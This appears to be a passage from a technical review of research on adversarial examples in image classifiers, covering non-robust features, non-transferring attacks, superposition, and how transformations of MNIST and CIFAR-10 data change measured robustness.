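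However, an adversarially trained network determined what each robustified image kept, so the images reflect that network's training as well as the properties of the original photographs. The non-robust set, made the same way but with a standard network, is a partial control. Training on it gave almost no robustness, which shows that the rewriting alone was not enough but also confirms that the benefit came from the adversarially trained network. The comparison therefore changes the data but also introduces some effects of a different learner. Changes that need no trained network, such as altering pixel values by a formula, avoid this problem.

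The new network was also less robust than the one that supplied its images. Part of the loss comes from distribution shift. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on test images robustified the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that fixing flaws in models will not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples while datasets contain useful features that a small perturbation can reverse. They allow that only some architectures may be able to learn these features. They also say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset, or that flaws in a particular model cannot cause them.

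### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool one network without containing anything another network could learn from. He trained a target network f and ten more networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. His attack then minimised

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

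The left-hand term pushes f towards the wrong class t, while the sum keeps the other ten networks on the correct class y. A perturbation that would fool all the networks therefore does little to improve the attacker's objective.

He tested whether these examples fooled a freshly trained network, and then used them to build a shifted-label set. The budgets were 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 2.5 in ℓ2, five times the ℓ2 budget of the original experiment. The last two columns show how often a network trained on each set gave test images their true label or the shifted one:

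| Attack | Fools target network | Fools new network | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring attack almost always succeeded against its target, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the true classes. Adversarial examples with and without useful features therefore exist for the same network, images and perturbation budget, so removing every useful but fragile feature from CIFAR-10 would not guarantee a robust network.

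Engstrom and colleagues accept this and see it as support for their account of transfer. If attacks transfer because networks learn the same fragile features, then perturbations that do not transfer should be useless for training, and they were. In their own experiment with five architectures, the ones that learned more from the shifted-label set were also fooled more often by attacks from the original network.

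They also argue that their networks mostly learned fragile features rather than robust ones, because the networks gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2%. But when Nakkiran used ordinary PGD in ℓ∞, his network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, by 40.4% to 23.7%. So whether a network mostly learns fragile or robust features from these images seems to depend on the attack and the training details.

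Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no fragile features in any ordinary sense. Its images are the size of CIFAR-10's and are either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise. 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier withstands any ℓ∞ attack of up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed the network's prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

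This vulnerability comes from the learner's attempt to fit every label, including the wrong labels in the data distribution. Nakkiran found that both the wrong labels and the pixel noise were essential to the effect. So the data contribute to the vulnerability even though they contain no fragile pattern that predicts the class.

### Whether other learning methods can use the features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the non-robust features help learning methods other than the one that produced them. The networks so far used supervised learning, which trains directly on labels. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn from images without labels:

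- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise.

After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal outputs and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They divided this by the same method's accuracy after training on the original images. The overall score was the lowest ratio among the four methods, which included supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, the robustified set scored 0.791 and the non-robust set 0.307. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method rather than real features.

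That conclusion depends on a stricter meaning of "useful". The original definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label in the data distribution, and does not mention a learner. A faint pattern that lets a supervised network label new photographs correctly meets that definition, even if contrastive learning never picks it up. It may be unsurprising that the other methods miss such a pattern, since they get no labels while learning their features and the most visible content of a non-robust image is unrelated to its label.

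The experiment is better evidence for the interaction reading, since a supervised network learned much more from the same images than the others did. The pattern also held in reverse when Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network. Another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy with them, but the other three methods reached only 10% to 19%.

Their transfer tests help separate the effects of shared data from those of shared training, which the early work on transfer could not do. Attacks transferred well between different architectures with supervised training, but poorly between learning methods, even with the same architecture. Training on the same images is therefore not enough to make networks share mistakes. Attacks can still transfer partially between methods, though. An attack computed with the full contrastive loss reduced a classifier's accuracy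 only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal outputs away from those of the original image, reduced it to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss directly reduced it to 0.8%.

Li and colleagues also rebuilt the robustified set and used AutoAttack to test networks trained on it. With the usual flips and crops during training, a supervised network kept 19.5% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.85% under PGD. At 4/255 in ℓ∞ it kept only 12.4%, but the stronger attack made little difference there, since PGD had given 14.35%. The larger perturbation matters more, because changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.87.

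The robustness a model gets from a rewritten dataset also depends on the training recipe, even with the architecture and attack fixed. Without flips and crops, training on the same robustified images gave only 8.2% robust accuracy in ℓ2, while clean accuracy fell much less, from 81.8% to 77.8%.

### Superposition

The experiments above show that fragile features exist, but they don't explain how a network comes to respond so strongly to them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism inside the network. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature then has its own direction in the layer's space, but the directions cannot all be at right angles. If feature i has direction $\vec f_i$ and activation $a_i$, it produces a false signal in feature j of

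$$a_i\,\langle \vec f_i,\vec f_j\rangle$$

where the brackets measure how far the two directions overlap. On ordinary images this does little harm, because only a few features are active at once and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses weak signals. An attacker can instead activate many overlapping features slightly. If one feature has an overlap of 0.1 with the target and an activation of 0.1, it adds only 0.01 to the target. Fifty such features add 0.5, which may exceed the threshold. The attacker can repeat this at every layer.

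Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a small model that compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. They varied sparsity, which is how often each input feature was zero. When features are usually zero, the model can pack more of them into the same space with little interference. Across 30 models, those that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where pairs of features shared one dimension in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing at a given sparsity, which suggests that packing and vulnerability affect each other.

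In this model, the researchers controlled superposition by changing the data. Sparse features encourage packing, and the limited number of dimensions makes it necessary. Superposition is therefore compatible with explanations based on data, and is one way the distribution and the size of a network could jointly produce vulnerability. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, which makes the models harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide part of the effect, since fewer active features should make a model more robust.

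The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody can count the features in a ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis instead trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. It rebuilt activations with smaller errors on ResNet-18s with more robust training. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but activations could also become easier to rebuild for other reasons, such as varying along fewer directions. They also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as clean images in the last group of layers, which fits an attack that excites many overlapping features. However, they could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

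Gorton and Lewis explain the results on the relabelled sets by suggesting that perturbations contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on ordinary images. But if a perturbation fools one network only because of how that network happened to pack its features, a network that packs them differently should learn nothing useful from it. Their explanation therefore accounts for the 43.7% accuracy on the shifted-label set only if separately trained networks pack features in similar ways, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Gorton and Lewis did not test this.

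### Measuring whether an attack uses features of the data

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) developed a way to estimate which kind of weakness an adversarial example exploits. They call an example an adversarial bug if it does not work by adding or removing features of the data. Their method assumes that networks with the same training but different random starting weights learn mostly the same features. A perturbation that changes those features should therefore be detectable in the other networks, while one that exploits a quirk of the attacked network should not.

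For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same recipe and averaged their outputs into one set of class probabilities, $\tilde f(x)$. They then compared these probabilities for the original image and the adversarial one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The measure is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y_{\text{src}},\,y_{\text{adv}}}}$$

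The denominator is the average distance between clean images from the two classes involved. If an attack makes a network classify a dog as a frog, a value of 1 means that the change measured by the other networks is as large as the average distance between ordinary photographs of dogs and frogs. A value near 0 means that this change is almost zero, so the example is a bug of the attacked network.

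They attacked CIFAR-10 images with 100 steps of targeted PGD in ℓ∞ and scored only the attacks that succeeded. The last two columns give the share of successful attacks with a measure below 0.01 or 0.10:

| Network's training | Budget | Robust accuracy | Below 0.01 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
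| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Standard, on robustified images | 3/255 | 42.2% | 8.3% | 40.3% |
| Standard, on robustified images | 5/255 | 9.3% | 7.7% | 30.9% |
| Standard, on robustified images | 8/255 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 9.6% |

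With a very small budget, most successful attacks on the standard network were bugs or close to it, but with a larger budget, nearly all changed features that the other networks also use. With adversarial training, this change happened at much larger budgets. The pattern was similar on SVHN, the house-number dataset, where the share below 0.10 for a standard network fell from 34.7% at a budget of 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

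These shares cover only the perturbations that PGD finds, and an attacker could find others. Nakkiran's attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time at 8/255 with perturbations that hardly ever transferred. Bugs are therefore plentiful at that budget, even though only 0.2% of PGD's successes there fall below 0.10. PGD keeps lowering the loss for the target class after the label has changed, and using features shared by many networks is an effective way to do that.

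Two checks support the measure. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the relabelled sets and got 62.0% clean accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. When they used Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations instead, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. Perturbations that don't fool other networks therefore contain little that helps to classify real photographs.

The other check applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training to the adversarial examples. At a budget of 16/255, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Of the non-transferring examples, 85.7% returned to the original image's label, and only 3.9% kept the attacker's label. This suggests that bugs occupy small, irregular regions around an image. The result does not make random augmentation a reliable defence, because the researchers computed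 the attacks without augmentation, and an attacker who expected it could account for it.

Neither check fully separates the effects of the data from those of the learner. The networks behind each score share an architecture and a training recipe as well as a dataset, so a weakness that every ResNet-50 has would count as a feature of the data, even if another kind of classifier trained on the same images lacked it. Classifiers built on hand-crafted features would give a more independent comparison. Crawford and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets, and regard bugs and features as two ends of a continuum.

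They also kept the images the same and changed the training rule to sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. At 1/255, this cut the share of attacks below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average perturbation needed to alter the features of the data stayed at about 3/255, compared with 13/255 for the adversarially trained network, and at 5/255 robust accuracy was again only 0.7%. Changing the training rule can therefore remove many bugs and still leave the network dependent on fragile features.

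The measure also helps explain why training on robustified images protects a network much less than adversarial training does. At 8/255, the network trained on robustified images had 2.0% robust accuracy, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. (The attack aimed at one chosen wrong class per image, so 61.6% is not comparable with leaderboard scores, but both networks were tested the same way.) Li and colleagues had taken a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone cannot make a network robust. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the weaker network scored below 0.10, so most changed features that similarly trained networks shared. If bugs were responsible, most should have scored low.

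Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned non-robust features from the robustified images. To check, they used this network to build another robustified set. The new images looked like their random starting images, as those in the non-robust set do, and not like the images whose labels they had. This comparison was only visual, but it agrees with the attack scores. They suggest that a robust feature can consist of many fragile ones. If so, a standard learner can use the fragile parts without combining them robustly, and the same training images can support robust or fragile features, depending on how the network learns.

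## Rewriting the pixels or the task of MNIST and CIFAR-10

Researchers can change a dataset's images with a formula, without using a trained network to select what to keep. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, used simple formulas to change the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR-10 while keeping the labels. They trained new networks on the changed images and attacked test images changed in the same way. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, kept the images the same and changed what the network had to label in them.

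### Equal clean error, unequal robust error

Suppose T is an invertible change to the images, so no two different images become the same. If h is the most accurate classifier for the original images, then undoing T and then applying h is just as accurate on the changed images. The lowest possible clean error therefore stays the same. Robust error can change, because T can move images of different classes closer together or further apart while the perturbation budget stays fixed.

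Ding and colleagues give an example in which every image has d pixel values, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In one version, the label depends only on whether the first value is above 1/2. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can flip the label only if that value lies within ε of 1/2, so the robust error is 2ε. With CIFAR-10's d = 3,072 and a budget of 8/255, that is about 6%.

In the other version, an invertible map has spread the same information over the whole image, and the label depends on whether all the values sum to more than d/2. A classifier that uses this rule still makes no errors on clean images. But an image's distance from the boundary is now

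$$\frac{\big|\sum_i x_i-\tfrac{d}{2}\big|}{\sqrt d}$$

The average square of this distance equals the variance of a single pixel value, which is at most 1/4. Moving every value by ε in the same direction covers a distance of ε√d. By Markov's inequality, at most 1/(4dε²) of the images lie further away than that, so

$$\text{robust error}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

This is about 92% for the same d and ε. The true figure is higher because evenly spread values have a variance of 1/12, so the sum typically differs from d/2 by about 16. The attacker can shift the sum by 96, which makes practically every image vulnerable.

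The 92% is the robust error of the most accurate classifier, which need not be the most robust one. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be right half the time under any attack. The example therefore shows that robust error is hard to predict from clean error, but it does not give the ceiling R*.

### Smoothing and saturation

Ding and colleagues gave MNIST more grey values, like CIFAR-10's, and pushed CIFAR-10's values towards 0 or 1, like MNIST's. To smooth an MNIST digit, they averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a small window and kept the larger of the average and the original value, which gives the strokes a grey fringe. To saturate a CIFAR-10 image, they applied this formula to every value:

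$$\hat x^{(p)}=\text{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12$$

At level p = 2 nothing changes. Higher levels push values towards 0 or 1, and an infinite level rounds them all the way. At level 16, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes

$$\frac{0.2^{1/8}}{2}+\frac12\approx\frac{0.818}{2}+\frac12\approx 0.91$$

and 0.4 becomes about 0.09. The gap between the two grows from 0.2 to 0.82. Other gaps shrink: 0.8 and 1.0 become 0.97 and 1.0, which are closer together than the budget of 8/255. Saturation therefore exaggerates the difference between darker and lighter than mid-grey, and nearly removes differences within each half.

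The researchers used standard training to measure how hard each version was to classify, and adversarial training with PGD to measure how hard it was to classify robustly. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Saturation level | Standard training: clean | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust | Predictions the attack could not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
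| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7% on the fully rounded ones, while the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Most of the gain came by level 8, where a network with standard training still reached 93.3% clean accuracy. At level 16, the attack changed only 1.6% of predictions, so nearly all the remaining errors were mistakes the network also made on clean images.

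Smoothing had the opposite effect on MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 98.1% on digits rounded to pure black and white, 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% on the most heavily smoothed ones. Standard clean accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.3% throughout.

Ding and colleagues also trained a network on the rounded digits with a method that proves an upper limit on robust error, independent of any particular attack. The limit was 3.00%, with 97.65% clean accuracy. On the original digits, the same method gave a limit of 37.70%. That figure overstates the difficulty of the original digits, because a limit proved this way can be far above the true error, and the adversarially trained network had less than 5% error under PGD.

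### Why rounding helps

Arithmetic explains part of the saturation result. In an ordinary image file, the two values nearest to mid-grey are 127 and 128 out of 255. At level 16, the formula moves them to about 0.25 and 0.75. A change of 8/255 then cannot move any pixel across 0.5, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes the attack, as it can on black-and-white digits. A network with standard training correctly labels 80.3% of fully rounded test images, so adding a rounding step before it would guarantee a robust accuracy of 80.3% on the level-16 images, slightly more than adversarial training achieved.

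This puts a lower limit on R* for the saturated images, so saturation changes what is possible at this budget. It may also explain why the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy levelled off near 80%. A network can reach about that accuracy when its input shows only whether each value is above or below mid-grey. The adversarially trained network may have learned something close to rounding, although Ding and colleagues did not examine what it had learned.

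Rounding would protect the original CIFAR-10 images much less, because an attacker can push any value within 8 steps of mid-grey across it. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tested this kind of defence, in which the classifier reduces the number of pixel values. Reducing MNIST pixels to two values raised a standard network's robust accuracy from zero to at least 75%. On CIFAR-10, a palette of 300 colours gave at most 17%. Saturating ordinary photographs before classification therefore does not give the high robustness of the saturated images, since an attacker can alter the photographs first.

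### Changes of exposure and outline

Ding and colleagues also tried gamma correction, a milder change that could arise from differences between cameras. It replaces each pixel value x with $x^{\gamma}$, which brightens an image when γ is below 1 and darkens it when γ is above 1. They varied γ from 0.6 to 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy hardly changed under standard training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely under adversarial training.

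Gamma correction changes some gaps between pixel values much more than others. The values 0.1 and 0.2 end up 0.13 apart at γ = 0.6 and 0.07 apart at γ = 1.4, while the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 changes only from 0.16 to 0.21. A training method's score on one version of a dataset may therefore poorly predict its score on photographs with a different exposure.

For a larger change, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and ran an edge detector over it to leave only outlines:

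| Images | Standard training: clean | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The edge images were harder to classify with standard training, yet robust accuracy on them was 21 points higher. A dataset that is harder to classify is therefore not always harder to classify robustly. But edge detection is not invertible, because it discards information, and it produces pixels that are either on or off, which makes rounding effective again. The attacker also altered the edge images directly. If a classifier detected edges in a photograph as its first step, an attacker could alter the photograph to create or erase edges.

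### Room to move and distance between classes

Saturation pushes pixel values towards the ends of the allowed range, leaving the attacker less room. A pixel in the middle of the range can move by ε in both directions, but a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one. This restriction multiplies across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the volume of allowed perturbations is on average smaller for a fully saturated image than for an original one by a factor of about $2^{2988}$.

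Ding and colleagues tested whether the lost volume explained the robustness by letting PGD push pixel values below 0 and above 1. Robust accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated CIFAR-10, and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original images. The largest drop was on black-and-white MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%. The lost volume therefore explains almost none of the effect. This makes sense if the useful direction for an attacker is towards the other end of the range, since raising a white pixel above 1 does little to make it look black.

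Saturation also moves images of different classes further apart. Ding and colleagues measured this by taking each image's average ℓ2 distance to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes, then averaging over the tenth of images in each class with the smallest result. This distance generally rose with robust accuracy, but the original MNIST digits were slightly more robust than the most lightly smoothed ones, even though the original digits' classes were closer together.

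They then matched the distances directly. They shrank the contrast of the original and the black-and-white digits until the classes were as close together as in a smoothed version. If distance were the whole explanation, the three datasets in each row below would be equally robust:

| Distance between classes | Smoothed | Original, lower contrast | Black and white, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
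| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Matching the distances did not close the gaps, and Ding and colleagues don't fully explain why. The reason may be that ℓ2 distance is the wrong measure for an ℓ∞ attack, which limits the change to each pixel separately. In the last row, lowering the contrast put the black and white pixels at about 0.1 and 0.9. Both are still more than 0.3 away from 0.5, so rounding still defeats the attack completely. A contrast below 0.6 would have removed that protection and made the test harder.

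### Whether the yardstick changed

The researchers kept the budget at 8/255 while saturation stretched the images, so the saturated images may seem robust only because that budget is smaller relative to the differences between classes. A uniform stretch would have exactly this effect. If it doubled every difference between pixels, an attack with a budget of 8/255 could do no more than an attack with 4/255 could do to the original images.

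The same argument applies to any invertible change T, provided the classifier is the best possible one. Suppose the attacks allowed on a transformed image were exactly those allowed on the original, transformed by T. Every classifier for the original images would then have a counterpart for the transformed ones with the same robust accuracy, so R* would not change. Any difference in R* therefore comes from applying a fixed budget to images with a different geometry. Saturation, for example, doesn't make frogs and trucks inherently easier to tell apart.

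The size of the budget can produce effects this large. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked a small, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at several budgets. Its error was 38% at 1/255, 68% at 4/255 and 92% at 8/255. The budget can also reverse a comparison, as this network was the most robust of four at 1/255 and the least robust at 8/255. Risse and colleagues argue that a budget can only be judged large or small relative to the data. They recommend reporting accuracy over a range of budgets, which Ding and colleagues did not do for their variants.

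But saturation increases some differences between pixel values and reduces others, so a smaller effective perturbation does not fully describe its effect. At level 16, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change a pixel that was originally 0.9 by the equivalent of moving it to about 0.73, a change of more than 40/255 in the original image. Saturation makes light and dark pixels easier to change and pixels near mid-grey harder to change. The network stays accurate only because it can classify the image from the part that the attacker can no longer change.

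One argument for keeping the budget fixed is that researchers chose budgets such as 8/255 to represent changes that people would hardly notice, and stretching an image does not obviously make a change of 8 steps harder to notice. If visibility sets the budget, the saturated images really are easier to protect. Ding and colleagues did not measure how visible the perturbations were on the different versions, so their experiment can't show which budgets would be equivalent for people.

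Either way, the result counts against using robust accuracy at one budget as a measure of a training method alone. It supports the selection reading in that the same learner, adversarial training, had very different robust accuracy on different data. However, the study did not report how robust the networks with standard training were.

Ding and colleagues varied the size of the network, which allows a rough test of whether the effect of saturation depends on network size. Increasing saturation from the original images to level 16 raised robust accuracy by 36.2 points in their widest network and by 30.0 points in one a sixteenth as wide. The 6.2-point difference is small compared with either gain, so saturation helped both networks by similar amounts.

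The widest network also had 90.3% robust accuracy on the original training images, compared with 43.2% on test images. Because it could separate the classes robustly on images it had seen, its low test score is not good evidence that the classes lie too close together. Much of the difficulty was in generalising to new images, and robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images was still rising with more training data when the researchers reached the full training set.

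### Digits and objects in the same image

To separate the effects of the images from those of the task, Kunhardt and colleagues studied networks with standard training. They enlarged MNIST to 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels so that the same networks could learn from it and from CIFAR-10. The three architectures were LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet-50, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. For each architecture, they drew 20 sets of random starting weights and used each set once for every dataset, with the same training settings, so that a lucky start could not favour one dataset.

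Networks reach about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST but only about 80% on CIFAR-10 with this training. To compare them, the researchers defined a measure R from the accuracy f(ε) under an attack of size ε:

$$R=\frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

R is the area under the accuracy curve, divided by the area it would have if accuracy never fell. An R of 1 means the attack did not reduce accuracy, and an R near 0 means it made the network misclassify almost every input. They attacked with FGSM at nine perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.3 and estimated the area from those points.

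They then made blended images by averaging a digit M and a CIFAR-10 photograph C pixel by pixel:

$$F=0.5M+0.5C$$

They reshuffled the pairs throughout training so that no digit went with any particular object. One set of networks learned to name the digit and another to name the object. The images were statistically the same for both sets, and only the labels differed. At the end of training, the average values of R were:

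| Images and task | LeNet | ResNet-50 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 0.521 | 0.572 | 0.313 |
| Blended, digits | about 0.25 | 0.296 | 0.150 |
| Blended, objects | 0.087 | 0.084 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, objects | 0.097 | 0.139 | 0.034 |

The middle two rows show the effect of the task. R is much higher for digits than for objects in all three architectures. Comparing MNIST with the blended digits shows the effect of the images, since adding a photograph roughly halved R without changing the task. Adding a digit to the photographs also lowered R for object recognition, but by much less in absolute terms. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that images and task both matter.

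The blending also changed the contrast, which makes the effect of the photographs harder to interpret. In MNIST, a white stroke differs from its black background by 1, and blending halves that difference to 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can then darken the stroke and lighten its surroundings until they match. On the original digits this would take a budget of 0.5, which is outside the tested range. Lower contrast alone could therefore account for much of the drop, and training networks on half-contrast digits without photographs would show how much.

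Contrast may also contribute to the effect of the task. Both tasks use the same blended images, but a digit's strokes stand out strongly, while telling a cat from a dog may depend on much fainter differences. The comparison shows that the images alone do not determine robustness, because the labels determine which differences matter. It does not show that recognising digits is more robust than recognising objects when both sets of classes are equally far apart.

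Kunhardt and colleagues also trained networks on one dataset and then continued training on the other, to see whether robustness carried over. The results were mixed:

| Final dataset, after training on the other | LeNet | ResNet-50 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.521 → 0.503 | 0.572 → 0.569 | 0.313 → 0.321 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.097 → 0.109 | 0.139 → 0.115 | 0.034 → 0.032 |

Each cell shows R without the earlier training on the left and with it on the right. Training on CIFAR-10 first made the final MNIST network slightly less robust with LeNet and slightly more robust with the fully connected network, and it made no difference with ResNet-50. Training on MNIST first made the final CIFAR-10 network more robust only with LeNet. No change was larger than 0.024, while R differed between the two datasets by at least 0.27 in every architecture. The dataset a network learned last therefore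 affected its robustness far more than the one it learned first.

### How much a one-step attack can show

All of these values come from FGSM. Kunhardt and colleagues argue that they did not need stronger attacks because they were not proposing a defence and FGSM already fooled the networks. But comparing networks requires an attack that comes about equally close to the worst case on each network, and FGSM may come much closer on one than on another.

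Their own curves show that the attack sometimes fell well short of the worst case. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose again at some of the larger budgets. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker who may change pixels by 0.3 can also change them by less. A single large step can overshoot the region where the network makes a mistake, so the measured accuracy includes images on which a more careful attack would have succeeded.

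This matters more because the range is so wide. A budget of 8/255 is only about a tenth of the way from 0 to 0.3. A network that kept all its clean accuracy up to 8/255 and none beyond it would have an R of 0.10, which is less than the 0.139 of the undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s. So at least a quarter of that 0.139 must come from budgets above 8/255. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Crawford and colleagues attacked with PGD had almost no accuracy left at 5/255, which would limit its R to about 0.07.

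The difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 probably does not depend on the attack, since it is large, appears in all three architectures and agrees with the results of adversarial training. The effect of the task is also large, but it needs to be tested with PGD. The differences due to earlier training are so small that a stronger attack could easily remove or reverse them. Using twenty networks per condition makes the averages precise, but it can't correct an error that the attack introduces in all of the networks.

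### Contrast and image size

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, changed one simple image property at a time. They retrained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with half, normal or double contrast, and separately with smaller or larger images. They used standard training and several attacks, including PGD, with ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

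Robust accuracy mostly rose with contrast. On MNIST, clean accuracy was about 98% at all three contrast levels, but the half-contrast network's robust accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower than the others' at 2/255 and as much as 33 points lower under FGSM at 16/255. The yardstick argument predicts this gap. If halving the contrast halves every difference between pixels, an attack of 2/255 is as large relative to those differences as one of 4/255 at normal contrast. At 16/255, however, the double-contrast networks were sometimes less robust than the normal ones. Strong contrast does more than rescale the images, because it can push pixels past the end of the range, where details disappear.

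The results for size were less consistent. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks were most robust on the smallest images, 14 by 14 pixels, in all but one comparison. On CIFAR-100, they did better on the original 32 by 32 images than on smaller or larger versions. Pan and Zufelt suggest that shrinking these images removes details the network needs to tell a hundred classes apart. The CIFAR-10 networks could not reach 65% clean accuracy on resized images when trained from scratch, so the researchers started from weights trained at the original size, which makes the comparison unequal. On ImageNet, every attack reduced accuracy to 3.1% or less, too low to show any trend.

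Two later experiments used larger photographs. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at widths of 64, 128 and 320 pixels. Vulnerability to PGD rose with resolution, although the estimated number of independent ways the images varied stayed almost constant. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and tested many architectures, including some designed to be robust. The distortion needed to fool the models on a fixed share of images fell steadily as image size increased.

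Image size alone need not change what the best classifier can do. Suppose we replace each pixel with a block of four identical pixels. A classifier can recover the original image by averaging each block. If an ℓ∞ attack changes each pixel by at most ε, each average also changes by at most ε, so the classifier faces the original problem and R* stays the same. If a network trained on the enlarged images is less robust, the cause is how it learns. Pan and Zufelt enlarged their images by interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels instead of copying them, but this also adds no information about the object.

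Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument points to a mechanism in the network itself, since a small ℓ∞ attack raises the loss roughly in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many common architectures with random starting weights, this sum grows as the square root of the number of input values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 16 times as many values as one of 56 by 56, so an attack of the same size would raise the loss about four times as much. This effect exists before the network has seen any data, though training could strengthen or weaken it.

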